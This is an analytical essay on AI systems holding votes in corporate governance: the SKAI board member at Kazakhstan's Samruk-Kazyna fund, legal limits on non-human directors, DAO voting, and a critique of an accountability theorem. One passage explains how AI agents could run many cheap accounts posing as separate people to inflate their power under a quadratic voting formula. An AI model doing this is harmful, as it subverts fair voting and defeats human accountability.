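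Chen, Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in a 2026 shape-description game. People were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they believed were AI, although the cause is uncertain. Willingness to adopt a description is closer to trust than to a judgement of fairness.

Neither experiment asked participants whether a decision was fair or had a committee decide anything that affected them. Suppliers' views may also depend on who won, as participants' ratings did in Cui and Yasseri's experiment with human and AI managers.

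Hiding an agent's role could make people more willing to accept a decision, since the bots in the prisoner's dilemma did best when people did not know what they were. But a supplier that doesn't know an agent voted can't object to that vote or ask how the agent was tested, so it has less reason to accept the decision.

Staff may also defer to an agent because of its place in the procedure. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that a machine's output can gain authority from delegation and organisational rules. If a contract can't proceed without the agent's approval, employees will treat that approval as important even if nobody has checked the agent's accuracy, so their compliance would show only that the rule works.

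To find out what its own suppliers accept, the company could randomly assign contracts to the managers, an agent or the mixed committee, and tell each supplier truthfully who decided. It should ask winners and losers about fairness and trust, record who appeals and who bids again, and analyse the two groups separately. If ratings typically vary by about one point on a five-point scale, the company would need about 75 answers for each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 points, as large as the one in the shape-description game. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of losing suppliers that bid again, it would need about 385 losing suppliers for each arrangement, so most companies could measure opinions long before they could measure behaviour.

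### An AI system on a state fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna, a fund wholly owned by the Kazakh government, holds the state's stakes in oil, gas, rail, energy and telecommunications companies. The prime minister chairs its board. An AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on 26 September 2025, and a few days later the fund presented it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI draws on internal and external regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI's first meeting dealt with the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

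By January 2026 SKAI had attended six meetings, each with three to seven agenda items, so it had dealt with between 18 and 42 items. It gives a written or spoken opinion on each item and bases its vote on that opinion. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said at a briefing that SKAI, like the other members, had voted "for" on practically everything (BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*).

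The membership dates in the *Board of Directors* chapter of the fund's report for 2025 imply that the board had six human members from SKAI's arrival until 20 December. If they had split three to three, SKAI's vote could have decided the matter, unless the chair had a casting vote. If all six agreed, SKAI's vote could not have changed the outcome.

The voting record is therefore weak evidence of SKAI's judgement, since a program that always voted "yes" would have done almost the same. SKAI may have assessed the proposals well, or it may have learned from the decisions since 2008 what the board usually approves. The fund's managers may also bring only uncontroversial proposals to the board. The few items on which SKAI did not vote "for" would be more informative, but BAQ.KZ gives no details of them. When SKAI joined, the news site Fergana asked whether it would help to reform the fund or was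 a publicity stunt, and the published votes are not enough to tell.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful. It runs on a Kazakh language model owned by the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The government owns the fund, appoints the board and controls the ministry. Nobody has reported that officials influenced SKAI's votes, but a system that its owner can retrain or reconfigure is not independent of that owner. The fund did not count SKAI among the four independent directors in its report for 2025.

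The fund also uses the name SKAI for a wider system that includes assistants for purchasing, finance, investment and legal work. The fund plans to involve AI in 70 per cent of management decisions within two years, according to Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*. If these assistants share a model with the AI board member, it may vote on proposals that similar software helped to prepare, and would then be likely to miss the assistants' mistakes.

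QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and asked the prosecutor general for a legal assessment. In a reply that QAMS published in January 2026, the regulator cited Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, which allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director. It said this rule binds every joint-stock company, including those with state owners. An independent director must also exercise professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, which includes a duty to act in the company's interests. QAMS concluded that the appointment carried serious risks and could reduce investors' trust.

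SKAI stayed on the board. In June 2026 the fund's railway company filed a draft prospectus in Hong Kong. Its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed by the government to improve transparency and decision-making. The description doesn't mention a right to vote. If SKAI could still vote, calling its appointment a pilot would not answer the regulator's objection.

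On 11 November 2026 Kazakhstan's security service detained Zhakupov and the head of the railway company on suspicion of corruption, and a court then ordered their arrest (Zakon.kz, *Женис Касымбек назначен новым главой "Самрук-Қазына"*, 2026). Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who chairs the board, called for stronger corporate governance (Kazpravda.kz, *Назначен председатель правления «Самрук-Қазына»*, 2026). On 1 December the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to run the fund. The same day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and ordered a package of reforms within a month (Astana Times, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, 2026).

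SKAI's position since then is unclear. The article on the new appointment does not mention SKAI. A copy of the fund's online list of board members includes it, but that copy also names Zhakupov as chief executive, so it must date from before he was replaced. The government could keep SKAI as a voting member, make it an adviser or remove it as part of the reforms.

The suspicions behind the arrests are unproven, and the reports do not link them to any proposal on which SKAI voted, so the arrests do not prove that an AI member is useless against corruption. But an AI member can detect only what appears in the data it receives. If a manager hides a payment from the board, a system that reads the board's papers will probably miss it too.

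### Who may legally hold a vote?

Other jurisdictions have rules similar to Kazakhstan's. In the American state of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so an AI agent can't vote there either. German law limits membership of a stock corporation's management board and supervisory board to natural persons.

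British law is less strict, because only one of a company's directors must be a natural person and another may be a company. An AI system still doesn't qualify, since it is neither a person nor a company. Its owners could set up a company, let the system make that company's decisions and appoint the company as a director. But if that company were British, it would need its own human director, who could not avoid a director's duties by always following the software.

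A natural-person rule ensures that shareholders and creditors can hold somebody to account, but it does not guarantee that directors think for themselves. A human director can read out an AI system's recommendation at every meeting. Such a director would satisfy the rule but might still breach the duty to exercise judgement.

A company avoids the legal problem if its AI system only observes or advises, as the system at International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi does. An observer can still have real authority if the directors rely on its analysis, so the minutes should record what it recommended and why the directors agreed. If SKAI lost its vote, it could still give an opinion on every item, so the board would lose little of the analysis the fund wanted from it.

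These rules apply to boards. They don't generally stop a company from counting an agent's vote on an internal purchasing committee, as long as the board has approved the procedure and someone with authority signs the contract. The supplier then has a contract with the company, regardless of which committee members voted for it.

If an AI member's legal status is uncertain, a board can count every vote twice, once with the AI and once without. If both counts give the same result, the decision would probably stand even if the AI were later ruled never to have been a member. If they differ, the board should treat the result without the AI as binding until a court or regulator has settled the AI's status. Comparing the counts would also show how often the AI's vote changed the result, evidence that is missing in SKAI's case.

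### Votes held by software

Some organisations have no such rule about who may vote. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Members usually vote with digital tokens, and those with more tokens get more votes. The program checks whether a vote carries the right cryptographic key but can't detect whether a person or an AI agent used it.

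Participation in a DAO therefore depends on ownership. An agent that votes with its owner's tokens gives the owner no extra votes, however many copies of it run. This changes if the DAO tries to limit the power of wealth. Under the formula that Chandra and colleagues use, the objector who paid 36 had a strength of 36. If he divided the money among nine accounts with 4 in each, his strength would be (9 × 2)² = 324, more than three times that of the five supporters. AI agents could run such accounts cheaply and make them look like different people, so the formula works only if every account belongs to a separate, verified human. Chandra and colleagues assume this and leave the verification to other systems.

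Technical standards for identifying agents are at an early stage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers and found only isolated work on AI agents in blockchain governance, with no common analysis of the security risks. Of 13 standards written directly for AI and agents on the Ethereum blockchain, only two were final. Even reliable identification would not solve the whole problem, because ten correctly registered agents may still take instructions from one owner.

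### Who answers for a joint decision?

If the committee approves a contract that goes badly wrong, the company has to decide who was responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that no acceptable answer exists for some groups of people and AI agents. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and set four conditions, or axioms:

- Attributability: only members who helped to cause the outcome can have a share.
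- Foreseeability: a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop between people and agents. For example, an agent proposes a contract, a manager objects to the price, and the agent revises the terms in response. Each influences the other, so neither can fully foresee the result. There is no loop if the agent proposes a contract, the manager signs or refuses, and the agent doesn't see her answer while the decision is still open.

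How far anyone can foresee the outcome depends, in this model, on two properties of each agent, both measured from 0 to 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how independently of her it forms its beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two and take the lowest result among the agents in the loop, which we can call *A*. They argue that no member can foresee the joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. In a loop with *k* members, the shares can therefore add up to no more than

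k × (1 − A)

If this is less than 1, part of the responsibility belongs to nobody. That happens when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, the limit that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon.

For example, suppose a manager and two agents form a loop, and each agent scores 0.9 on both properties. *A* is then 0.81, so each of the three can have at most 19 per cent of the responsibility. Together they can have at most 57 per cent, which leaves at least 43 per cent unassigned. The horizon is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten, so small loops are the most likely to cross it.

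Tibebu and Shemtaga invented the numbers in their examples. A hospital with three AI systems has an *A* of 0.175 and a trading firm with eight agents has 0.621, both below the horizon of 0.67. The trading firm crosses the horizon only when they make its agents more autonomous. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which tests whether the formulas are consistent but not whether they describe real organisations.

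They advise lowering the agents' autonomy or avoiding small loops. They think more audits would not help by themselves, because an audit after the fact doesn't change what the members could have foreseen.

### Are the axioms reasonable?

Foreseeability and completeness conflict even without an AI agent or a loop. Suppose a manager decides alone to sign a contract that she knows has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, foreseeability limits her share of the responsibility to 10 per cent, while completeness requires her to bear all of it.

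Adding people doesn't reliably remove the conflict. Each member's probabilities for the possible outcomes add up to 1, so five members' probabilities add up to 5. If the contract could turn out in six ways, their probabilities for at least one outcome must add up to less than 1, and the members can't take full responsibility for that outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a full allocation always exists below the horizon and in groups without loops. But they assume in their proof that the members' probabilities for an outcome add up to at least 1, and these examples show that this assumption can fail.

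An independent agent also probably need not be unpredictable. An agent might form its beliefs without any input from the manager, act against her wishes every time, and still always choose the cheapest supplier. Its *A* would be 1, which in theory means she could foresee none of its choices, but in practice she could predict them all.

The foreseeability axiom is the one to give up, because it lets a 10 per cent risk create only 10 per cent of the responsibility. Courts usually ask whether a person should have guarded against a risk, and someone who carelessly ignored a small one can be liable for the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several defendants liable for a harm that it can't divide among them.

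They also show that the result depends on treating responsibility as individual. If attributability required only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility would disappear. Organisations already work this way to some extent, since a company answers to its suppliers for contracts its staff sign, even if nobody can work out who proposed a particular clause.

The axioms are also too weak in that they allow AI agents to have shares of responsibility. In the hospital example, a division that satisfied all four axioms could assign part of the responsibility for a patient's death to a treatment program. The program can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its licence. The shares would add up to 100 per cent, but the patient's family could hold people to account for only some of the responsibility.

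The theorem therefore doesn't show that accountability is impossible above a certain level of autonomy. Its emphasis on feedback loops is still useful, because if a manager and an agent exchange 20 drafts of a contract, it may be hard to tell afterwards who introduced a bad clause and who should have noticed it. The company can keep each draft with its author's name and decide in advance who answers for what. One manager could answer for approving the contract, another for testing the agent before the company gave it a vote, and the company itself for any loss to outsiders.

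If the three agents outvote both managers to approve a contract, the only people who can be meaningfully questioned about it are the two who opposed it. The company could prevent this with a decision rule that requires at least one manager in every majority that approves a contract.

With five independent members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, requiring at least one human vote in favour would reduce the share of good contracts that pass from 83.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the share of bad contracts that pass from 16.3 to 15.0 per cent. If the agents' mistakes were as strongly correlated as those of different AI models, the share of good contracts that pass would fall from 78 to 73 per cent, and that of bad ones from 22 to 16 per cent. In return, a human who supported each approved contract could sign it and explain the decision to the suppliers that lost.
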